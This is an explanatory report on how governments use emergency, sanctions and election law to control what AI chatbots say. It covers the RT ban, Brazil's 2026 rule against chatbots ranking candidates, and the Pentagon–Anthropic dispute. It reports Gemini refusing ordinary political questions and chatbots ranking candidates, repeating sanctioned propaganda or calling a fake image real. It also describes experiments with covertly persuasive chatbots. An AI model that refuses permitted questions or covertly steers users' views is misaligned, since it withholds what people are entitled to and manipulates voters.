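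The test binds states, and its enforcement is weak. The Committee can criticise a government but cannot compel it to comply. China signed the Covenant but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on its rights directly in American courts. The test is still useful to a provider with users in many countries, because most governments have formally accepted it and it gives the provider grounds for refusing that do not depend on American law.

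### Suspending rights under Article 4

Article 4 of the Covenant allows a state to derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of its obligations during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the government has officially proclaimed. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The government must also tell the other parties to the Covenant, through the UN Secretary-General, which obligations it has suspended and why, and later when the suspension ended. These notices are public, so a provider's lawyers can check whether a government that invokes emergency powers has sent one.

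Even in an emergency, states can never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, the bans on imprisonment for debt and on retroactive criminal punishment, the right to recognition as a person before the law, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Freedom of expression is not on this list, though the Committee holds that no emergency could require a state to suspend the freedom to hold opinions. A state that derogates properly may therefore restrict what a chatbot tells its users more than it could in normal times.

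Article 4 sets no maximum period, but in General Comment 29 (2001) the Committee derived a time limit from the requirement of strict necessity. Measures must be exceptional and temporary, and the government must limit their duration, territory and subject matter to what the emergency requires. A government should seldom need to derogate to make a demand about a chatbot, because the three-part test already permits restrictions that are necessary for national security or public order. A government that says it needs more usually wants to restrict something it cannot show to be dangerous.

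### The EU's crisis powers

Article 36 of the DSA is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency power over online services. EU lawmakers added it late in negotiations, in spring 2022, in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Digital rights groups objected to a draft that would have let the European Commission, the EU's executive, use the power on its own. In the final text, the Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators.

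The power applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. The Commission can require such a company to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, to take effective and proportionate measures against any such contribution, and to report back. The measures last for up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. It must publish its decision. The company chooses the measures, so the Commission could not use Article 36 to dictate a chatbot's account of a war. But the Commission can tell the company to reconsider measures it finds ineffective, and the DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so a company worried about a fine would probably try to guess which measures the Commission wanted.

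Article 48 covers crisis protocols, which are voluntary plans that companies and authorities agree on in advance. The Board can recommend that the Commission start drawing one up. A protocol might commit a company to display official information prominently, name an emergency contact or assign more staff to complaints. It must define the circumstances that activate it, limit its duration to what is necessary, protect freedom of expression and provide for a public report afterwards. Protocols suit chatbots better than urgent requests made during a crisis do, because the parties can negotiate the wording of a notice before anyone is in danger.

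On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Article 36 takes effect with those duties, so in early December 2026 the Commission cannot yet use it against ChatGPT.

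The designation may also cover only part of the product. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that it rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and that most people use the chatbot without necessarily searching the web. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The crisis power could therefore cover answers with links but not answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone.

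Some AI search is already covered. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been on the list since 2023, and in March 2024 the Commission questioned both under the DSA about the risks of their generative AI features. The Commission does not appear to have designated any other stand-alone chatbot.

### Emergency statutes in the United States

The US Constitution has no clause that suspends free speech in an emergency. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war, and the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Emergency powers come from statutes, and well over a hundred provisions become available when a president declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president must name the provisions he intends to use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he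 renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision.

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and it lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use it to cut a Chinese chatbot company off from American customers' payments, or to bar an American provider from selling subscriptions in a hostile state.

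Congress limited this power in 1988 and again in 1994. The president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information in any format, such as publications, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption for informational materials when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because the restrictions would have stopped Americans exchanging videos with people abroad.

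A chatbot's answers look like informational materials too, but the Treasury Department, which administers sanctions, interprets the exemption as covering only works that already exist at the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes every answer to order. A provider could reply that the statute makes no such distinction and that, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. The exemption also excludes material under export controls meant to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism, and officials would probably describe a dangerous model that way.

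Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet. Even if it does, it is a power over facilities, so a president might use it to shut a data centre but could hardly use it to change a model's answers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, but this probably does not include the power to decide what a model tells the public.

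American emergency law is much better suited to cutting off a service than to changing its answers, and an official who wants different answers will find it easier to ask informally. Export control law, which the administration used against Anthropic's models in June 2026, does not require a declared emergency.

### The ban on RT and Sputnik

The EU's ban on two Russian state media outlets shows how these principles work in a war. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 1 March the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, prohibited operators from broadcasting, or helping others broadcast, the content of several RT channels and Sputnik in the EU. The ministers used their power to impose sanctions, since the DSA was not yet law.

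The regulation listed cable, satellite, internet providers and video-sharing platforms as examples of what it covered, but not search engines. The Commission soon wrote to Google that it covered them too, according to Engadget's *EU tells Google to delist Russian state media websites from search*. It reasoned that without search engines many people would never find the sites. It wanted links to the sites, and even short descriptions of their content, removed from search results in the EU. The regulation was an order, but the letter was only the Commission's interpretation of it. Google uploaded the letter to a public database of government requests.

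The channel RT France sued on 8 March. Fifteen judges of the EU General Court dismissed its case on 27 July in *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022). They applied the EU's version of the three-part test, which also requires a restriction to leave the essence of the right intact.

The judges found that the ban had a clear legal basis in the treaty articles on sanctions. They thought a channel funded by the Russian state could have foreseen that supporting the invasion on air might bring sanctions. In their view, the ban preserved the essence of free expression because it was "temporary and reversible" and RT France could still do research, conduct interviews and broadcast outside the EU. They also found that protecting public order and security in the EU and pressing Russia to end the war were legitimate aims.

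To assess proportionality, the judges first examined the Council's evidence. RT's head had described the group as an information weapon for use in wartime. In broadcasts from 24 to 27 February, many guests called the invasion defensive, and presenters seldom challenged them. The judges then considered milder measures, but decided that banning particular content would be practically impossible on a rolling news channel and that a warning banner would have little effect. They also cited Article 20 of the Covenant, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and interpreted it as covering repeated statements in support of a war already under way.

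RT France complained that it had not been heard before the ban. The judges replied that the Council had no time for a hearing in the first days of a war, and that a hearing would not have changed the outcome because the broadcasts had undeniably taken place.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, called the General Court's application of human rights law "deeply-problematic". One reason for unease is the precedent the judges relied on most, a European Court of Human Rights ruling about a Moldovan television channel. Moldova's broadcasting regulator had penalised that channel several times before withdrawing its licence. France's regulator had never penalised RT France, but the General Court dismissed this as irrelevant. The evidence of Russian control was strong, but the judges deferred heavily to the Council on whether anything short of a total ban would have worked.

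The finding on milder measures in RT France transfers least well to AI. A provider can remove one site from a chatbot's sources without changing the rest of the service. It can also put a label next to a citation, where the reader sees it together with the claim, which is more precise than a banner on a television channel. A government that cites RT France to justify a broad restriction on a chatbot would have to explain why neither measure is enough.

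### What the ban means for chatbots

Four years later, courts were still deciding whom the ban covered. German prosecutors charged three people over a blog that had allegedly posted RT videos on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free to read and had collected about 60,000 euros in donations. The Commission's guidance said that the ban applied to commercial or professional activity, so a German court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether people who lived on donations counted as operators. The Court ruled in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) in Case C-67/25* (2026) that they do. It defined an operator as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, however small or brief the activity and whoever pays for it. The judges added that the Commission's guidance was not legally binding and had narrowed the ban without justification.

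The judgment does not mention AI, but its definition is broad enough to cover a provider whose chatbot reproduces an RT article for users in the EU. It is less clear whether the definition covers a summary in the chatbot's own words, or a quotation in an answer that explains why the article is false. The provider also cannot safely rely on informal assurances from the Commission, since the bloggers could not rely on its published guidance.

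The best evidence of how often chatbots use such material comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes its test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers chose five topics connected with the war, such as peace talks and Ukraine's recruitment of soldiers. For each, they wrote a neutral question, a biased question that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" question that demanded material to support one. They put all fifteen questions to each chatbot in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, using new accounts and connections through EU countries, and collected 300 responses.

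Nearly 18 percent of the responses cited a source that the researchers attributed to the Russian state. The figure was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer the loaded questions. The language of the question made little difference.

These numbers include citations of official Russian channels and covert sites linked to Russian intelligence as well as RT and Sputnik. The EU has not sanctioned all of these sources, so the numbers do not measure breaches of the ban. One Gemini response, for example, cited a report by Russia's foreign ministry. Comparisons between chatbots on a single topic rest on about fifteen responses each, so one or two citations can change the ranking. The evidence for an effect of wording is more convincing, and it suggests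 that people who ask for Russian talking points get more of them. Some of those people have good reasons for asking. In one malicious question, a self-described journalist asked for examples of Ukraine seizing men off the street for the army, which a real journalist might well want to investigate.

The test also showed that a blocked site's content can still reach users through other sites. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted. Grok quoted posts on X by RT journalists. ISD recommended that providers either exclude Russian state sources or label them clearly, and it asked the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots. Labelling seems better for most users, because seeing that a claim comes from RT helps them judge both the claim and RT. But if the ban applies to chatbots as broadly as the judges' definition suggests,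 labelling an article would not make it lawful to reproduce.

Providers had not solved the problem by the following summer. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported similar new findings in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The Insider covered tests RSF ran in June and August, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok agreed to reproduce material from sanctioned outlets when asked. The tests do not show whether the companies had decided that the ban did not apply to them or had not built a working filter.

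### Whether speed excuses a lack of process

Governments often argue that a crisis leaves no time for procedure, and in the first hours they may be right. An order to stop a chatbot sending people towards a flooded road would be useless if it came after a week of submissions. The EU General Court accepted a version of this argument in the RT France case, but urgency excused the Council only from hearing the broadcaster first. Within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Council still published a regulation with written reasons and an expiry date, and it had to defend that regulation in court less than five months later. An official who phones a provider during a crisis can also send an email that names the law, the reason and the end date.

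The argument from speed also weakens as time passes. The General Court noted that in early March 2022 people expected the war to be short, and it relied on the 31 July expiry date when it called the ban temporary. On 26 July, the day before the judgment, the Council extended the ban to the end of January 2023 (Kukava, 2022, *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU*). RT France had warned that it might not survive, and in January 2023 it announced that it was closing, after the French authorities froze its accounts under later sanctions. The ban was still in force in the summer of 2026.

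The war was still going on then too, so the ban had lasted longer than the rush, but the emergency was not over. American examples are clearer. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. When the main export control statute lapsed in 2001, President Bush declared an emergency to keep its rules in force, and Congress took until 2018 to pass a replacement. After the Paris attacks of 2015, France kept a state of emergency for two years, and ended it only after parliament had written milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law.

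Some emergencies do end. Congress and President Biden terminated the Covid-19 national emergency in April 2023, about three years after it began. Emergencies that end on time also attract less attention than those that don't. Still, renewing a measure usually takes only a signature, while ending it exposes a politician to blame if something then goes wrong. A restriction on a chatbot is especially likely to linger because few users will notice it and complain, and a line in a system prompt stays until someone deletes it.

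The DSA caps Article 36 measures at three months, with a limited extension, whereas the Council can renew its sanctions indefinitely. A provider that agrees to an emergency filter can set its own limit without waiting for a law, by having the filter switch off on a fixed date so that the government has to make its case again.

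## Elections: rules on what chatbots say about candidates

Elections are scheduled well in advance, so a government that wants to restrict chatbots before one has time to hold a hearing, publish a rule and let companies prepare. Brazil did all of this for its October 2026 general election, but three leading chatbots were still ranking the candidates weeks after the rule took effect.

### The ban of March 2026

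The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer quoted in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, traced this system to 1932, when reformers decided after decades of fraud that legislators had too much interest in the results to run elections. The law requires the court to issue its instructions by 5 March of an election year. In January 2026 the court's president at the time, Justice Cármen Lúcia, warned that chatbots could contaminate the vote. The court held a public hearing in February, collected 326 suggestions about its campaign rules, and unanimously approved changes to them on 2 March.

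The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties, even if the user asks. Their systems may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly". They also may not make sexual images of candidates or election advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, told his colleagues that the ban on recommendations would stop algorithms interfering in voters' decisions. Richter (2026) noted in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the court also protected spontaneous political expression in universities and schools before the campaign, to avoid the censorship seen in earlier elections.

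The same resolution bans publishing new AI-made images or voices of candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The chatbot ban has no set period. It took effect in March, months before the parties formally chose their candidates, and will stay in force until the court amends the standing resolution, which it revises from one election to the next.

The resolution's wording is also broad. A recommendation is easy to recognise, but a chatbot that correctly tells a user about a candidate's criminal conviction has arguably disfavoured that candidate, and the resolution makes no exception for true statements. Even a list of candidates might be said to favour whoever comes first. Still, the Brazilian branch of Article 19, a free expression group that usually objects to limits on speech, listed the chatbot rule among the improvements in its note on the changes (Artigo 19, 2026).

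Lawyers disagree about whether the court had the power to write the rule. Neisser said a resolution can fill in the details of a law but cannot create new penalties or unlawful acts, though he added that Congress widened the court's authority over digital technology in 2009. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, called the regulation of AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory" because no clear statute covers it. Under the three-part test, a limit on speech must have a basis in law, so a company could challenge the rule on that ground. But it would first have to go to the court that wrote the rule, and then probably to the Supreme Court, which supplies three of the electoral court's seven members.

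João Victor Archegas of the Institute for Technology and Society, a Brazilian research centre, thought compliance might require structural changes, since a company could hardly build a separate version of its model for one election. That is true of retraining, but a company could instead add a few temporary lines to the system prompt for users in Brazil.

### The tests that followed

A few weeks after the ban, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok who the best candidates would be. All three gave rankings, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), which carried AFP's report. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the best options technically were Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Freitas had already ruled out running for president. The chatbots ranked President Lula between second and fifth, praising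 his experience but questioning his age. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival in the polls, came last or did not appear.

OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and continues to refine its models. Google replied that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that its answers do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Neither reply really addressed the rule, which forbids the ranking even if the user asked for it, and regardless of whose view it reflects.

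AFP also found an error that the ban on rankings does not cover. Its fact-checkers had established that a picture of Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation for fraud was fake, but Grok called it real and gave a date for the meeting. Bolsonaro had recently urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". A false answer like this may harm a candidate more than being ranked fourth in a list.

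As the vote approached, the campaign group Eko published a study in August, and the electoral prosecutor opened an inquiry in September. Prosecutors can gather evidence and bring a case, but only the court can impose a penalty.

### The order to file a plan

The March resolution also required internet companies to write compliance plans but left the details for later. Nunes Marques, who had by then succeeded Cármen Lúcia as the court's president, set these out in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria TSE nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), an ordinance published on 30 July. Companies had until 16 August to file their plans, just over two weeks after publication and seven weeks before the first round of voting.

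The duty falls on companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, including those that let users generate content with AI, although the court can ask a smaller service for a simplified plan. Nunes Marques left companies free to choose their technical methods, but each measure must have a deadline and an expected result that does more than repeat the legal duty. Statements of good intention do not count, and the court can order an audit.

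The penalties are much weaker. A company that misses the deadline gets five working days to comply. If it still fails to, the court publicly lists it as a defaulter and can demand the information directly. The company also cannot register to sell election advertising, which could affect a social network but would not affect a chatbot company that bans political advertisements, as OpenAI does.

*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed plans. X (2026) submitted one document for both its social network and Grok. The public version of OpenAI's plan deserves close attention because ChatGPT was among the chatbots that had failed AFP's test.

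### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. Article 15 of the ordinance, the part on AI systems, requires companies to describe the safeguards that stop a chatbot favouring candidates or recommending a vote. OpenAI replied that it uses several layers of protection and has no single election filter. The main ones are:

- the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, which tells ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to manipulate people's political views;
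- usage policies that forbid election interference, attempts to discourage voting, and campaign messages produced in bulk;
- training to refuse or redirect forbidden requests, with classifiers that check prompts and answers as they pass;
- reports from users and review by staff, who can restrict or close an account;
- links to sources, and live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night;
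- a ban on political advertising.

Article 15 also covers sexual images, attempts to get round the safeguards, labels on synthetic media and stress tests. OpenAI is more specific on these. It describes filters that check an image request before the model receives it and the resulting picture before the user sees it. It puts signed metadata and an invisible watermark in its images, but concedes that people can strip out the metadata and that its text has no watermark. It also reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks to find ways past the defences of one recent model, GPT-5.6.

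The neutrality safeguards are less convincing, mainly because they were already in force in April, when ChatGPT recommended Zema and a man who was not running. The Model Spec that OpenAI cites dates from December 2025, and its usage policies date from October 2025. The ordinance called for companies to list the changes they had made to their policies to comply with the electoral rules. OpenAI listed none and answered that its existing documents contained the relevant restrictions.

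Those restrictions mostly address a different problem. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for messages urging a particular group of voters to support a candidate, which ChatGPT should refuse. That user is trying to influence other people, but the court's ban also covers a single voter who asks for advice. The plan does not commit ChatGPT to declining voters' requests for rankings and recommendations, and promises only that the safeguards are meant to ensure such requests are handled suitably.

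What the court wants also conflicts with how OpenAI trains its models. The Model Spec treats refusing a subject because it is politically sensitive as a way of steering the user, and the company's test for political bias marks a model down for unjustified refusals. ChatGPT could satisfy both the court and OpenAI's standards by explaining what each candidate proposes and declining to pick one, a rule OpenAI could have written in a sentence.

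The bias test uses about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, and another model scores the answers. OpenAI reports that two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones, and estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 sampled ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias. These figures are useful for general political conversation, but they do not measure how often ChatGPT ranks Brazilian candidates when asked, which an outsider could test in an afternoon.

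OpenAI promises to prioritise orders from the electoral courts and to answer within the time the judge sets. Judges send orders through an online portal for official requests, where the court first needs an account. An order must be valid and identify the content, account, link or record concerned. This works for a shared conversation or a public custom chatbot. It works poorly for the answers the March rule prohibits, because a private answer about a candidate has no link for the judge to cite. The ordinance also called for each company's target compliance rate, but OpenAI gave no number.

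OpenAI's plan largely leaves out its API, the paid connection through which other companies build its models into their own products. The company argues that developers are responsible for obeying the electoral rules in their own apps because it does not control what they add or change. It makes a similar argument about outside services that display content inside ChatGPT. Its usage policies still apply to API customers, and a developer who tells a model to praise one party should answer for that. But an ordinary Brazilian app that passes a voter's question straight to the model will return much the same ranking as ChatGPT would. The app's maker will usually have fewer than five million users, so it need not file a plan. The ban still applies, but the court will probably never hear of the app.

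The plan has a public part and a restricted part that only the court's designated staff may read. The ordinance allows companies to withhold details that could reveal trade secrets or help people evade a safeguard, and to keep the specific results of stress tests confidential. For every measure, companies must still publish a minimum set of information, including an overall figure showing how far the measure achieved its aim, and they may not substitute a description of a process.

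In the public version, OpenAI says it will respect that minimum. But in the table summarising its AI safeguards, it has blacked out the evidence of results in every row. In two rows it has blacked out everything, including the name of the measure, although the ordinance forbids companies to classify a whole measure as restricted. It has also hidden its entire matrix of election risks. Companies may wait until after the campaign to report figures that depend on it, which partly excuses OpenAI, but doesn't explain why the public could see no result from the months when the ban was already in force.

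Brazilians voted on 4 October, with run-offs scheduled for 25 October. The companies must send the court a final report by 19 December, with the figures they measured during the campaign. If the public versions include those figures, Brazilians will be able to compare them with outsiders' tests. If they omit the figures, as the published August plan did, only the court will know how well the safeguards worked.

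### India's advisory of 2024

India tried a less formal method before its own general election. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March, seven weeks before voting began, his ministry sent an advisory to technology companies. The ministry told them to make sure their AI models did not threaten the integrity of the electoral process, and to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indians. The companies had fifteen days to report what they had done.

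No Indian statute required such permission or mentioned under-tested models. But the ministry cited the country's internet law and warned of penal consequences, so companies could not safely treat the advisory as optional. Start-up founders and investors protested. Chandrasekhar soon said the advisory was meant for large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the election warning and the requirement to label unreliable models.

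Between the two versions of the ministry's advisory, Google announced that Gemini would restrict its answers to questions about the Indian election. Google had already announced similar limits for elections generally in December 2023, before the quarrel began. Outsiders cannot tell how much the advisory contributed to the decision, and Google's own managers may not be able to either.

Brazil's rule has clear advantages over India's approach. The judges held a hearing, published a text, recorded their reasons and applied the rule to every large company, whereas the Indian ministry acted within days of a chatbot's answer that embarrassed Prime Minister Modi. Companies also knew exactly what Brazil's rule required, while those in India had to guess how a model might threaten an election, with the answer about Modi as the most obvious example.

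### Limits that companies set themselves

Google adopted one of the broadest restrictions of any company. Through 2024, Gemini declined a wide range of questions about elections and political figures and sent people to Google Search instead. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported that Gemini still refused many political questions, and sometimes would not name the sitting US president, while rival chatbots were discussing politics more freely.

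By April 2026 Gemini was ranking Brazil's presidential candidates for AFP, and Google defended the answers in its reply without calling them a malfunction. Google's general restriction had therefore either ended or stopped working, at least in Brazil, just as Brazilian law began to require a similar one. Voluntary limits like this can disappear without a hearing or an announcement.

OpenAI's current limits mostly apply to people who use its tools to influence others, and leave ordinary voters free to ask almost anything. Its guidance on political campaigning, updated in July 2026, forbids automated campaign calls, messages tailored to individual voters, invented endorsements and chatbots that speak to the public for a campaign. Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will deliver.

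Election officials have also obtained changes simply by pointing out mistakes. After President Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for adding a new candidate to the ballot had passed in nine states. That August, the chief election officials of five states wrote to Elon Musk, whose company made the chatbot, and Grok soon began directing people with election questions to Vote.gov, an official site. The officials had no obvious power to compel this change. They asked the company to correct a fact that anyone could check, and the correction did not hurt any candidate.

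### How far a chatbot can move a voter

The Brazilian court justified its ban by citing the danger that chatbots would influence voters' decisions. Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when someone directs it to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is harder than changing their survey answers.

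Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to hidden bias in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about one percentage point. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved opinion by 21 points.

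The difference may arise partly because the covert chatbot could make its case only when the user raised the subject, and partly because it probably had to keep its arguments mild to stay hidden. The result weakens the popular fear that a slight slant in everyday answers will gradually change a country's politics. It also strengthens the case for rules against chatbots that campaign openly, which can change many minds in a single conversation each.

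It is harder to change people's minds about candidates than about policies, since most people have firmer views about candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how far chatbots could do so in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the 2024 US presidential race, a conversation with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts and arguments, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so. Some of their claims were wrong, more often when they argued for right-wing candidates.

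None of these experiments tested a chatbot giving its opinion because a voter asked for it, which is what the Brazilian rule forbids. Someone who asks which candidate is best can discount the answer, and a ranking is much shorter than a conversation designed to change the person's mind. But Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters tend to assume chatbots are neutral and so examine their answers less critically. In his study of the 2025 Dutch election, about one person in ten was likely to use a chatbot to find out about candidates.

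Lula won the 2022 run-off by 1.8 percentage points. Suppose one voter in ten consults a chatbot and every chatbot favours the same candidate. As a rough estimate, a one-point shift among those voters, as in the covert experiment, would move about 0.1 percent of the electorate to the other side. A 21-point shift would move 2.1 percent, enough to reverse the result. Both figures are too high, because a shift in opinion on a policy does not translate fully into votes and chatbots do not all favour the same person.

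Chatbots can still lean in the same direction by accident. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers, using profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. More than half the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, one from each end of the political spectrum. They hardly ever chose some of the smaller parties, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly. The authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. The test is probably the best evidence for Brazil's ban on recommendations, since voters who asked would often have received wrong advice.

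### What voters and challengers lose

The case against the ban starts with how hard it is to choose candidates in Brazil. Voters fill several offices on the same day, and in 2022 more than a thousand people ran for federal deputy in the state of São Paulo alone. Hardly anyone can read that many manifestos. AFP found a user on X who had listed six criteria and asked Grok which candidate best met them. Websites in Germany and the Netherlands have offered this kind of matching for decades, using questionnaires that the parties themselves fill in, and few people there regard it as interference. An AI system that did the same in Brazil would be ranking candidates at a user's request, so its provider would be breaking the rule even if the result were accurate.

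Challengers have more to lose from these rules than incumbents. Voters already know who the president is, whereas an outsider needs them to ask about alternatives. The rankings AFP collected were unreliable, but they introduced Zema, a minor candidate, to people who might never have searched for his name. Challengers also need voters to hear about the incumbent's failures. The ban on disfavouring anyone "indirectly" gives a cautious company a reason to make its chatbot vague about every politician's record, which most helps the politicians with the longest records.

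The Dutch test complicates this argument, because small parties there fared badly in the chatbots' recommendations. Chatbots seem to help outsiders when they supply information about the candidates and hurt them when they recommend one. That supports a narrower rule than Brazil's. A chatbot could compare what the candidates propose, with links to their programmes, but decline to say who deserves the vote. The judges may have intended this, since they said their reason was to prevent vote recommendations, but their wording covers much more. A provider that wants to comply and still be useful to voters would do well to ask the court in writing whether a sourced comparison is lawful.

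The rule's breadth can do harm even when enforcement is weak. The resolution sets no specific penalty for a chatbot that ranks candidates. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but the amount is not fixed and a company could challenge it. Neisser said that the court can have content removed from social networks within an hour or two, partly because it has had agreements with them since 2018. He added in March that it had no such relationship with OpenAI and would probably not have one in time for this election. When several leading chatbots break a broad rule, the authorities can choose whom to pursue. They may choose the worst offender, or the company whose chatbot has just said something unwelcome about a powerful candidate.

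## War: the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its usage limits

Most governments that approach an AI provider want its model to do less, as Brazil's electoral court did, but in early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to lift two limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration ordered the whole federal government to stop using its products. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether officials acted lawfully.

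### Two limits and an ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, Anthropic supplied them with a version called Claude Gov through partner companies. Its usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

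That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Over the winter Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged polite emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary. Both sides were blunter in public, where Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

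On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

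Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He allowed up to six months for the change and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth's formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

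More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Could the Defense Production Act change a model?

Under the Defense Production Act, companies must accept the government's defence orders and fill them before other orders. Trump invoked it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it applies to a model's usage limits.

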